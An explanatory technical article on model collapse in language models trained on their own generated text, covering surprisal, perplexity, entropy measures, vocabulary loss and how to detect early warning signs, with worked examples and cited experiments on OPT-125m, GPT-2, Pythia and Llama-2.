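# Entropy, perplexity and vocabulary loss as warning signs of collapse in language models trained on their own output

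## How training on generated text degrades a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, usually to generate new text one piece at a time. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing. People once wrote nearly all of it, but a growing share now comes from other language models, because generated pages end up on the web and developers also generate training text on purpose. Training a model on text that an earlier version of itself generated is called recursive training. It can cause rare words to disappear and sentences to repeat, and after enough rounds the output may stop making sense. Researchers call this degradation model collapse, though they disagree about where it begins.

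### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model uses the preceding text, called the context, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

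Developers can adjust how a model samples each token. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Truncated sampling discards the less probable tokens: top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable ones, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods are common and often make text read better. But low temperatures and small values of k or p remove rare options from the generated text, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out, and in recursive training the next model trains on that text.

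### The loop and its data

The loop starts with generation 0, a model trained on human text. Developers sample text from it, train a new model on that text, then sample from the new model and repeat. *Context Collapse* (2026) reduces this procedure to two alternating operations, fit and sample. Each round of sampling and training is one generation.

How much a model degrades depends heavily on what developers do with the old data. Under replacement, they discard all earlier text, so the synthetic fraction (the share of a generation's training text that a model wrote) is 100% from the first round on. Under mixing, every generation trains on some human text alongside the newest output. Under accumulation, developers keep all earlier text and add each new batch to it, so the human text remains but its share shrinks. If every batch is as large as the original corpus, the synthetic fraction is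 one half after one round and nine tenths after nine.

Most of the early alarming results came from replacement, in which each model's training data are discarded before the next is trained. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) calls this highly unrealistic, since developers don't delete existing internet data after training a model. Replacement remains the worst case and the easiest to analyse. Results can depend on whether old data are replaced or kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on children's stories and found that error on test text rose under replacement but not when data accumulated. *Position* also describes a compromise in which all data accumulate but each model trains on a subsample of fixed size. Test error seems to level off under this compromise, though Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues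 knew of no proof.

The proportion of synthetic text in a model's training data does not by itself reliably predict collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output, and finds that a model collapses when a chain of training data connects it to a source with no stable data supply of its own. A model that trains only on the output of one stable model does not collapse.

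### Surprisal, cross-entropy, perplexity and entropy

Four related quantities describe how well a model predicts text and how varied its own output is. Suppose only four tokens can follow the context "They walked down to the".

| Next token | Share in human text | Generation 0: probability | Generation 0: surprisal | Later generation: probability | Later generation: surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
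| river | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.04 bits |
| house | 0.250 | 0.250 | 2 bits | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |
| quarry | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |
| weir | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal over a text. For generation 0 on human text, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3, or 1.75 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy, here about 3.4, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 3.4 equally likely tokens. Many programs use natural logarithms and raise e to the cross-entropy instead, which gives the same perplexity.

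Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities, so calculating it requires no outside text. For generation 0 it is also 1.75 bits, because the model matches the human shares exactly. The maximum for four tokens is 2 bits, when all four are equally likely.

The later generation in the table has a narrower output distribution. Its entropy is 0.24 bits, so its perplexity on its own output has fallen by almost two thirds, to 1.2. On human text, its cross-entropy is 3.34 bits and its perplexity has tripled to about 10. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported drop in perplexity unless they know whose text the model was predicting.

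Training minimises cross-entropy on the training text. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces the token frequencies of that text exactly, including quirks that arose by chance, and degradation starts with these quirks.

### Why rare words vanish

If a word makes up one thousandth of a model's output, the chance that a sample of 1,000 words does not contain it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A word ten times as common is absent from about one in 23,000 such samples. If each new model is fitted only to the word counts in a sample from the previous model, a word with a count of zero gets a probability of zero. No later sample can then contain the word, so no later model can recover it.

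This procedure is not biased against rare words. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the word's average frequency stays at one thousandth, because the runs in which it survives tend to overstate it, with 1.6 appearances on average. A word's frequency can rise and fall for many rounds, but it cannot recover once it reaches zero.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long collapse takes under replacement. They define collapse as a parameter of the model, such as the probability of a word, shrinking to zero or getting stuck in a small set of values. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, its probability of surviving k generations is at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). With λ = 1 and k = 1 the formula gives 63%, the complement of the 37% above. A word with ten occurrences has at least a 63% chance of lasting ten generations,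 but the lower bound for a hundred generations is under 10%. A word with a thousand occurrences is almost certain to last a hundred generations. Survival time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the original count.

The theory covers only single-word frequencies, but Suresh and colleagues also tested it on n-gram models, which predict a word by counting what followed the preceding few words. They used a corpus of Wikipedia articles and a million generated tokens per generation. Their bounds on the number of surviving tokens also held for these models. They concluded that forgetting is slow, at least for simple distributions and nearly ideal fitting.

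Unlike a model that estimates probabilities only from word counts, a neural network can still generate a word that is missing from its latest training text. Softmax never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, and a fine-tuned network, meaning one trained further from an existing state, keeps traces of words that the new text lacks. However, truncated sampling sets a word's probability to zero in every context where that word falls below the cutoff.

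Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, regard this sampling error as the primary cause of collapse and add two secondary causes, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation. A model with limited capacity may be unable to represent the true distribution even with unlimited data, just as a single bell curve cannot fit data with two humps. With imperfect optimisation, training may settle on a poor fit even though the model could represent a better one. Both can put probability on text that no human would write, and the next generation then trains on that text as if it were real. More capacity does not reliably help, because a more flexible model can either correct sampling noise or copy it more faithfully.

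### Narrowing, and how fast

The loss of words is one form of a more general narrowing. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for this narrowing in a simplified language model, whose training amounts to counting which token follows each context. For one context, let S be the sum of the squared token probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. In the four-token example, S is 0.34 for generation 0 and 0.94 for the narrowed model.

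Train a new model on n draws from the old one. Two draws from the new model amount to picking two of those n training examples, with repeats allowed. With probability 1/n both picks land on the same example and must agree. Otherwise they land on two different examples, which agree with the old probability S. The expected value after m generations is therefore

Sₘ = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵐ (1 − S₀),

which climbs towards 1 whatever the starting point. With n = 1,000 and a starting value of 0.01, it reaches about 0.10 after a hundred generations and 0.64 after a thousand. Seddik and colleagues define total collapse as the end of this road, where one token has all the probability, and prove that it always arrives under replacement. The winning token is a matter of luck, weighted by the original probabilities: a token that started with a 5% share ends up as the sole survivor in 5% of runs.

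Whether total collapse is a practical concern depends on n. Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar counting model and found that the waiting time is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset. Seddik and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because in their model n counts only the examples for a single context. There are so many contexts that most have few examples, and the output for those quickly loses variety. The two conclusions are compatible, since a model could keep its variety for common phrases almost indefinitely while its continuations of unusual ones shrink to a stock answer within a few rounds of training. An average over all text would show very little of this loss.

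Seddik and colleagues tested this account on a small GPT-2-style network that generated Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. The network's probabilities moved steadily away from those of the first generation when it trained only on generated text, but stayed stable when the training data still included real text. The network chose from only 65 characters, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with large vocabularies.

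### Why entropy can also rise

Sampling temperature makes falling entropy a less reliable sign of collapse than it would be if sampling noise were the only cause. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which each new output is added to the existing data and the model then retrains on all of it. At each step, the model's probabilities move slightly towards their temperature-adjusted values, with some noise added.

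In the four-token example, sampling at temperature T = 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 to roughly 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, and lowers the entropy from 1.75 to 1.19 bits. At T = 2 the probabilities become roughly 0.37, 0.26, 0.18 and 0.18, and the entropy rises to 1.94 bits, close to the maximum of 2. A model retrained on the sampled text learns part of this shift, and the next round of sampling adds to it.

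Marchi and colleagues proved that, if training reproduces the data accurately, the long-run outcome depends on the sampling temperature. Below a temperature of 1, a few outputs come to dominate, and in the limit of perfect fitting a single output almost always does. Above 1, the outputs split into a group that the model almost never produces and a group whose members it produces with nearly equal probability, so a language model generates noise. In both cases the original content is lost, and adding a limited amount of outside data along the way does not prevent this. At exactly 1, the probabilities do not drift systematically. If the training errors average out, the probabilities stay within a finite distance of their starting values, and a larger initial dataset reduces that distance. Marchi and colleagues compare this case to a marginally stable system, which an arbitrarily small disturbance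 can make unstable.

These results describe what happens after infinitely many steps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, kept all the data, and saw no rise in test error over the few generations they ran, so the limit may be far beyond what anyone would run in practice. The results are still useful for monitoring because they show that entropy can fall or rise when a training loop goes wrong. An alarm triggered only by a fall will miss a model whose output is turning into noise.

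### What counts as collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails of the distribution, which contain rare words and unusual constructions. This can go unnoticed because common words make up most of any text and the model still handles them well. In late collapse, the model settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. This stage is hard to miss. In their experiment with a small language model, the ninth generation continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits in assorted colours.

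Other researchers define collapse differently. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition yet. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 publications by hand and counted eight definitions. Three concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise, or a rise without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's output: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole clusters of similar text disappear or blur together, the rare tail vanishes, or text appears that the real data would never contain. The last is a change in the scaling law, the usual relation between the amount of training data and the error.

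These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image generator whose error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who define collapse as error that keeps growing, cited the same figure as evidence that accumulating data prevents it.

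The definition of collapse can also change within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues proved that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to samples from the previous one produces a curve arbitrarily far from the original, with a variance that goes to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this distance comes from drift in the curve's centre, not from the shrinking variance. Such drift is neither a loss of tails nor a blurring of clusters. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* measures lost information instead of distance. It finds that the drift and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the loss, and that the variance shrinks "without obvious distributional shift".

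*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) requires only that a generator eventually produce nothing but new, valid strings of a language, even when its examples include its own past outputs and their mistakes. This replay of past outputs does no damage if the guarantee is that a fixed number of examples suffices for every language, but it can make the task impossible if the number may depend on the language.

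The disagreement over how to define collapse matters in practice because different definitions call for different tests. A count of distinct words directly helps detect loss of the distribution's tail, while perplexity on human text helps detect error. A model can pass either test and fail the other, so reporting "no sign of collapse" without specifying which kind is incomplete.

### What a warning sign has to do

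A warning sign is useful only if it appears before the harm does. Checking this requires a separate measure of harm with its own threshold, such as a set rise in perplexity on human text or a drop in the share of correct answers. The lead time is the number of generations between the signal crossing its alarm threshold and the harm crossing its own. If the signal crosses at generation 3 and the harm at generation 7, the lead time is four generations. If both cross in the same generation, the signal only confirms the harm. A shrinking vocabulary can warn of lost coherence or accuracy, but it can't serve as a warning when the harm of concern is the loss of rare words, because that loss is already happening.

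The sign must also be absent from healthy runs. Ordinary training can often cause false alarms, since any model that adapts to a narrower kind of text will change its vocabulary and entropy. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Under recursive training, GPT-2 lost distinct words while using the remaining ones more evenly. Fine-tuning on human text can produce the same pattern while the model's predictions improve. A study that looks only at collapsing runs cannot detect such false alarms, however early the sign appears in those runs.

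A warning sign must also appear early enough to act on. In the counting model, sampling more text does not bring back a word whose count has reached zero, so restoring it requires stored human text or an earlier copy of the model. A warning one generation ahead is early enough only if someone computes the signal on the newly generated text before the next round of training begins.

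## Choosing which perplexity to track

Perplexity is an obvious candidate for a warning sign because training software already computes the cross-entropy used to calculate it. Each perplexity score measures how well one model predicts one text, and in recursive training both the model and its output change with each generation. Someone monitoring this process can choose among three perplexity scores.

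| Score | Model that predicts | Text it predicts | A rise suggests | A fall suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference perplexity | Current generation | Held-out human text, the same each time | Worse fit to human writing | Better fit, often because the model has adapted to that kind of text |
| Self-perplexity | Current generation | Its own newly generated text | More varied output, or noise | Narrower output |
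| Scorer perplexity | A fixed outside model | The current generation's output | Unusual or incoherent text | More predictable text, perhaps repetitive |

### How to compute the scores

All three perplexities are calculated the same way. Developers split the text into tokens and cut it into blocks that fit the model's context. They run the model over each block, record the probability it gives each actual next token, and convert the average surprisal to a perplexity. The probabilities have to come from the model's full distribution at temperature 1, even if the developers generate text with truncated sampling. With truncation, a single token below the cutoff would have probability zero and make the perplexity infinite.

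Reference perplexity is the only score that compares the model with human writing. Its logarithm, the cross-entropy, is the sum of the entropy of human text and the model's excess error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The entropy of human text does not depend on the model, so if the text stays the same, a rise in reference perplexity means the excess error has risen. Nobody knows that entropy exactly, so a single reference perplexity means little without a starting value to compare it with.

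Self-perplexity depends on the sampler as well as the model. If developers sample at temperature 1 without truncation, the logarithm of self-perplexity estimates the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Truncating the distribution or lowering the temperature reduces self-perplexity even if the model has not changed, so doing either midway through a run can look like collapse.

Scorer perplexity requires only the generated text, so an auditor can compute it without access to the model's probabilities. The scorer must stay fixed and never train on the loop's output, or it will drift along with the model being checked.

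### The OPT-125m experiment

These measurements began with an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on real test articles from 115 to 34. They called this model generation 0. They then divided the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset, and the cycle ran to generation 9. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

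When later generations trained on no original text, their perplexity on the real test articles reached 53 by generation 9, according to *Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. It reached only 37 when a random 10% of the original data went back into training each generation. Shumailov and colleagues plot these values but don't list them. They describe the loss without real data as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which must be the size of the increase, since generation 0 already had a perplexity of 34.

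The models with 10% original text trained for ten passes over their data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of real data. The generated text came from beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random, and this may have caused some of the narrowing.

Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, digitised the published curves and found that most of the rise in reference perplexity came within one generation, after which perplexity levelled off above its starting value. Mullett also divided each run's excess over its starting perplexity by the largest excess it had reached so far. That ratio settled at about 0.75 without real data and 0.45 with 10% of it kept, so perplexity had fallen part of the way back from its peak.

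The text seems to have kept getting worse while perplexity stayed flat. In the one passage that Shumailov and colleagues print, generation 1 placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires but still wrote readable sentences about architecture. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 produced a list of jackrabbits. One passage is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that degradation has stopped when perplexity levels off.

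Shumailov and colleagues also measured a form of scorer perplexity by using the frozen generation-0 model to score passages from later generations. Over successive generations, more passages had low perplexity, meaning that the original model would readily have written them, but the tail of passages with very high perplexity also grew longer. The researchers describe this tail as text that the original model would never produce, although a model that samples from its full softmax probabilities would produce it very rarely.

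An average can hide a spread like this. Suppose that every passage from a healthy model has a scorer perplexity of 20, and that later four passages in five score 10 and the fifth scores 320. If the passages are equally long, the perplexity of the whole collection is still 20, but the median passage score has fallen to 10 and the plain average of the passage scores has risen to 72. All three summaries are correct but show different trends, so it is safer to plot the full distribution of passage scores.

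### When self-perplexity and reference perplexity disagree

Training makes a model better at predicting text like its training data. In recursive training, the previous generation produces that data, which resembles what the new model will write. Self-perplexity can therefore stay low or keep falling while the model moves away from human writing. Two more versions of the model in the earlier four-token example show the main possibilities.

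| Model | river | house | quarry | weir | Self-perplexity | Reference perplexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches human text | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 bits |
| Favours the wrong words | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 0.9 bits |
| Narrowed | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 10 | 3.1 bits |
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 bits |

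The gap is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of reference perplexity to self-perplexity. The model that favours the wrong words has the same self-perplexity as the healthy one because it assigns the same probabilities, but to different words. Measuring its perplexity on its own text would therefore not reveal the problem, however much text was sampled.

A fall in self-perplexity is also ambiguous. A model that specialises in weather reports will, with good reason, become more certain of its next word. Its reference perplexity on human weather reports will fall too, so the gap between the two scores will stay small. Reference perplexity can detect an increase in error, but it can't show whether the output has narrowed or spread out. A widening gap means that the model has become more certain than its accuracy on human text justifies, which neither score can establish alone.

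The gap still cannot replace the scores themselves. The noise model has lost all information about which words are common, but its gap is zero, the same as the healthy model's, so only its higher reference perplexity distinguishes the two.

Srivastava measured something close to this gap in GPT-2, starting with a model adapted to human text and training it over nine generations on text sampled with top-p at 0.8. Reference perplexity on a held-out novel rose from 50.3 to 2,189. The model's average next-token entropy on human passages, converted to a perplexity, fell from 26.3 to 2.4. By the end, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three tokens, and it was usually wrong about which ones. The difference between the two measures grew from 0.9 to 9.8 bits.

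That second measure used human text as context instead of the model's own, so it is not self-perplexity. Srivastava calculated the entropy after top-p truncation and the reference perplexity without it, which accounts for part of the starting gap. A real model will rarely start with a gap of zero, so the useful figure is the change in the gap since generation 0, measured with the same sampler and similar prompts each time.

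### Why reference perplexity can improve at first

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model the subject matter, style and formatting of its new training text. In WikiText-2, for example, a hyphen inside a word appears as "@-@", which a model trained on ordinary web pages is likely to give a low probability. Learning such conventions lowers perplexity on the test articles and probably accounts for some of the drop from 115 to 34.

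Generated text can teach some of these conventions too. If generation 0 is a general-purpose model and its prompts come from the reference domain, generation 1 may predict that domain better than generation 0 even though it has already lost rare words. The benefit of adaptation then partly offsets the damage from recursive training, and reference perplexity measures only the net effect.

Whether perplexity appears to rise or fall can depend on the starting value. After nine generations without real data, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 53, which is 56% higher than that of the fine-tuned generation 0 but less than half the original OPT-125m's 115. Using the original model as the starting value could therefore make a collapsed model look improved.

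One remedy is to fine-tune on human text from the reference domain before the loop begins and use the result as generation 0. Another is to train a parallel model for the same number of steps on human text only. The difference between the two perplexity curves then estimates the damage from the synthetic data. Srivastava trained three such parallel models from GPT-2, and their reference perplexity fell to 0.60 times its starting value. A recursive run that ends at its starting perplexity under the same conditions has done worse than these models, even though its own curve looks flat.

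### What an average over tokens hides

Reference perplexity weights each kind of token by how often it occurs in the reference text. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 34, or 5.09 bits per token, on a text in which one token in a thousand is a plant name. If the next generation gives every plant name a hundredth of its former probability, the surprisal of each name rises by 6.64 bits, but the average over all tokens rises by only 0.0066 bits, and perplexity goes from 34 to 34.2. If the model also gives every other token a probability half a per cent higher than before, perplexity falls slightly.

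An alarm set at twice the starting perplexity would never detect this kind of loss. Plant names alone could double the total only by becoming 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely. Yet a sample of generated text that used to contain a hundred plant names would now contain about one. By the estimate of Suresh and colleagues, the names would also have lost most of their remaining lifetime in the loop.

The solution is to sort the reference text's tokens, before the loop starts, into bands by their frequency in a large human corpus, then compute perplexity for each band. In the example, perplexity on the plant names alone rises a hundredfold. This method requires a long reference text. Srivastava's evaluations on additional books each covered 15,300 predicted tokens. That is more than enough for an overall average, but a sample of that size would include only about 15 tokens from a class as rare as the plant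 names.

### How the reference text changes the verdict

Srivastava also tested whether the choice of book affects which models count as degraded. The experiment used 15 recursive runs of Pythia-160m, a 160-million-parameter model, with five for each of three sampling methods. A run counted as degraded if its final perplexity on the book was at least twice the starting value. Every comparison used the same models, generated text and cutoff.

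| Reference text | Runs at or above twice the starting perplexity |
|---|---|
| *Sense and Sensibility* | 11 of 15 |
| *Persuasion* | 12 of 15 |
| *Moby Dick* | 15 of 15 |
| *The Adventures of Buster Bear* | 15 of 15 |

Four runs that pass on *Sense and Sensibility* therefore fail on *Moby Dick*. On *Persuasion*, the results differ only among the five runs that sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, which ended at 1.84, 1.93, 1.94, 2.07 and 2.09 times their starting perplexity. The ten runs with other samplers all exceeded the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1.8, every run would have counted as degraded on *Persuasion*. The choice of book mattered because several runs finished close to an arbitrary cutoff.

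The choice of book did not affect whether heavily degraded models exceeded the cutoff, as all 100 of Srivastava's GPT-2 runs did so on all four books. In the GPT-2 runs with untruncated sampling at temperature 1, the average increase ranged from 3.43 times on *Sense and Sensibility* to 4.48 times on *Moby Dick*. The evidence covers only two small models and English fiction, and the choice of text could have a larger effect for a model that handles code, several languages or technical writing.

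The cutoff is just as questionable. Without real data, OPT-125m ended at 1.56 times its starting perplexity, so one of the best-known examples of model collapse would pass Srivastava's test. Anyone monitoring for collapse should choose several reference texts in advance, including some far from the training domain, and report each result separately. An average can hide a large loss on one kind of writing if results on the rest are stable.

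### What to record with each result

The first choice is the exact reference text, including its edition, passages and formatting. In one of Srivastava's experiments, runs scored on the raw text of a novel ended at 30.7 times their starting perplexity. A later version used the novel as a list of words joined by spaces, along with a different training procedure, and ended at 62.3 times. Because the formatting and the training procedure both changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from formatting.

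The record should also include any overlap between the test text and the training data. A model may predict a text well because it has already trained on it, and Srivastava did not know which of the books were in the original training data of GPT-2 and Pythia. Only a search of the training data for the passages themselves can settle this, because knowing its general contents is not enough. *Dreams are more “predictable” than you think* compared perplexity on WikiText-2 and on dream reports. OLMo was trained on part of Wikipedia and should have had a clear advantage on WikiText-2, but the difference between the two texts was smaller for OLMo than for GPT-2, possibly because the WikiText-2 articles were missing from OLMo's share of Wikipedia.

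Overlap with the test text can also enter later, when developers add human text to repair a model. Srivastava tried this at generation 8 and compared each repaired model with a copy that received no human text. When the added text was the second half of the novel used for testing, final perplexity was 3% of the copy's. With the King James Bible, it was 19%. At generation 1, text from the novel lowered perplexity to 73% of the copy's but the Bible raised it to 115%, so part of the apparent recovery came from training on the test novel.

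Perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because it is calculated from the average surprisal per token. Suppose two models both assign a 1,000-word passage a total surprisal of 6,000 bits. One model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,200 tokens, giving 5 bits per token and a perplexity of 32. The other's splits it into 1,500 tokens, giving 4 bits per token and a perplexity of 16. The models predict the passage equally well, at 6 bits per word. Bits per word or per character are therefore better for comparing models with different tokenizers.

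Perplexity depends partly on context length. Srivastava's test blocks from the additional books had 256 tokens, so the model predicted each token from an average of 128 earlier ones. Blocks of 64 tokens would reduce that average to 32, and perplexity would normally rise without any change in the model. Short blocks also cannot reveal that a model still writes good sentences but loses track of the subject after a few paragraphs.

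## Measuring the entropy of a model's output

Researchers often cite a fall in entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is, as evidence of collapse. But they use the word for at least three quantities, which can change by very different amounts in the same run, so a reported fall is hard to interpret unless the report names the quantity.

| Quantity | Required access | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
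| Next-token entropy | The model's probabilities | More certain predictions in individual contexts |
| Word-frequency entropy | Generated text only | Heavier use of a few words |
| Entropy rate, estimated from repeated phrases | Generated text only | Longer and more frequent repeats |

### How to compute each entropy

Next-token entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over many contexts. If p(v | c) is the probability of token v in context c, the entropy for that context is

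h(c) = −Σᵥ p(v | c) log₂ p(v | c).

Developers run the model on a set of contexts, compute the entropy of its probabilities over the whole vocabulary for each one, and average the results. If the contexts are a fixed set of human-written passages, any change in the average between generations comes from the model, but if they come from the model's own output, the contexts change too.

This calculation needs the full distribution, which many commercial services don't provide. In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) had only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. This understates the entropy at steps where many tokens are plausible. Mitchell left out sampling temperatures above 1 because too many sampled tokens fell outside the top 20.

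Word-frequency entropy needs only text. Split the text into words, convert them to lower case and count them. If word w occurs f(w) times among N words, the entropy is

H = −Σ (f(w)/N) log₂ (f(w)/N).

Word order has no effect on the result, but text length does, because a short sample misses many rare words. Comparisons between generations therefore need texts of equal length.

The entropy rate is the average amount of new information each word adds when all the earlier words are known. *Large Scale Entropy Rate Estimation* (Dębowski, 2016) informally describes it as the average number of yes/no questions that someone who knows the language needs to guess the next letter of a text from all the preceding ones. For words X₁, X₂, …, it is the limit of H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) as n grows. No finite text determines that limit, so researchers estimate it, for instance from the lengths of repeated phrases.

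In theory these quantities are closely related. The average next-token entropy over a long text is the entropy rate per token if the contexts come from the model's own text and the probabilities include any truncation or temperature setting. Word-frequency entropy cannot be lower than the entropy rate when both use the same units, because knowing the earlier words cannot increase the average uncertainty about the next one. Published measurements often don't show these relations because they use human contexts for one quantity and a single short document for another.

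### Certain predictions can still produce varied text

Suppose a model always continues "Good" with "morning" and "Thank" with "you". The next word is certain in each context, so the model's next-token entropy is zero. If the two contexts are equally common, half the generated words are "morning" and half are "you", so the entropy of the pooled words is one bit.

Srivastava gives an exact formula for this difference, using the collision probability, which is the sum of squared probabilities S from the earlier account of narrowing. Write C for the average collision probability within contexts, and P for the collision probability after averaging the distributions of all the contexts into one. Then

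P = C − V,

where V is the variation between contexts: the variance of each token's probability from one context to another, added up over all tokens. The formula follows from the definition of variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. In the example, C is 1 because each context allows only one word. Each word's probability is 1 in one context and 0 in the other, which is a variance of ¼, so V is ½ and P is ½. The collision entropy, −log₂ P, is one bit. Collision entropy belongs to the Rényi family of entropies and gives common words more weight than Shannon entropy does.

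Srivastava measured all three terms on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 200 contexts of 48 tokens from four novels and story collections. The last two columns convert C and P to bits.

| Temperature | C (within contexts) | V (between contexts) | P (pooled) | −log₂ C | −log₂ P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.885 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 5.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.568 | 0.017 | 0.77 | 5.84 |
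| 1.0 | 0.265 | 0.255 | 0.010 | 1.91 | 6.63 |
| 2.0 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 5.29 | 10.75 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 makes the model almost certain of its next token. The within-context entropy falls by 92%, but the pooled entropy falls by only 15%, because different contexts still lead to different words. Someone who only counted words could easily miss this change.

These contexts came from human books, so they stay varied whatever the model generates. In recursive training, the model generates most of its own contexts. If its output becomes repetitive, the contexts become more alike, V shrinks, and the pooled entropy can fall much further. Word counts may therefore change sharply only after the model's text has become repetitive.

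### Ten rounds of training on Llama-2

*Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2026) measured word frequencies and next-token probabilities in the same runs. The researchers used Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, and texts from Wikipedia, BBC news and abstracts of computational linguistics papers. The model extended a fixed set of 1,000 human-written prompts from 64 tokens to 128. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the resulting documents and repeated the cycle ten times. They define collapse as a high concentration of next-token probability on a few tokens.

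Their "linguistic entropy" is the word-frequency entropy of a document divided by the logarithm of its number of distinct tokens. Over ten rounds it fell by about 7.5% when they combined the three collections, by 8.7% for Wikipedia alone and by 4.7% for the abstracts. They found no such decline when they fine-tuned the model on human text instead.

Dividing by the logarithm makes this a measure of how evenly a document uses its words, regardless of how many distinct words it has. One continuation from the fifth round consisted of "The church is a" repeated over and over. Four words used equally often have an entropy of 2 bits, and log₂ 4 is also 2, so this loop alone would score 1, the maximum. If the score also covered a prompt of 64 different words, and the loop filled another 64 words, it would be 0.82, and the human prompt would be the only reason for the lower score. Anyone using this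 measure should say whether it covers the prompt, and report the unnormalised entropy as well.

Gambetta and colleagues measured next-token predictions on 1,000 prompts from documents they had kept out of training. For each prompt, they took the 100 most probable next tokens and calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when all the tokens are equally probable and approaches 1 when one token has nearly all the probability. For the earlier four-token example ("They walked down to the"), it is 0.31 for the healthy model and 0.72 for the narrowed one. The researchers also counted a prediction as collapsed if one token had a probability above 0.99.

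Both the average Gini coefficient and the share of collapsed predictions rose over the ten rounds. On Wikipedia prompts, the most probable token had a probability above 0.9 in more than half of cases by the fifth round. On the abstracts, this was still true in fewer than half of cases after the tenth. For one abstract that broke off at "In this", the original model made "paper" only slightly more probable than several alternatives. By the tenth round, "paper" had nearly all the probability.

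Gambetta and colleagues measured a large rise in certainty and a fall of a few per cent in word-frequency entropy, which is consistent with Srivastava's formula, although they used different prompts for the two measurements. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-0.6B showed the same trends. All the runs sampled at temperature 0.6 with both top-k and top-p truncation, which favours likely tokens in every round, so the results are weak evidence about untruncated sampling at temperature 1. The 64 human-written tokens at the start of every training document limited the damage. When the researchers shortened this prompt to 32 tokens, all their measures worsened faster.

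### More confident on human text, and more often wrong

A model's entropy may fall because it has learned its subject better. That doesn't explain the fall in Srivastava's GPT-2 runs with top-p sampling at 0.8, where next-token entropy on human passages dropped steeply while reference perplexity rose more than fortyfold.

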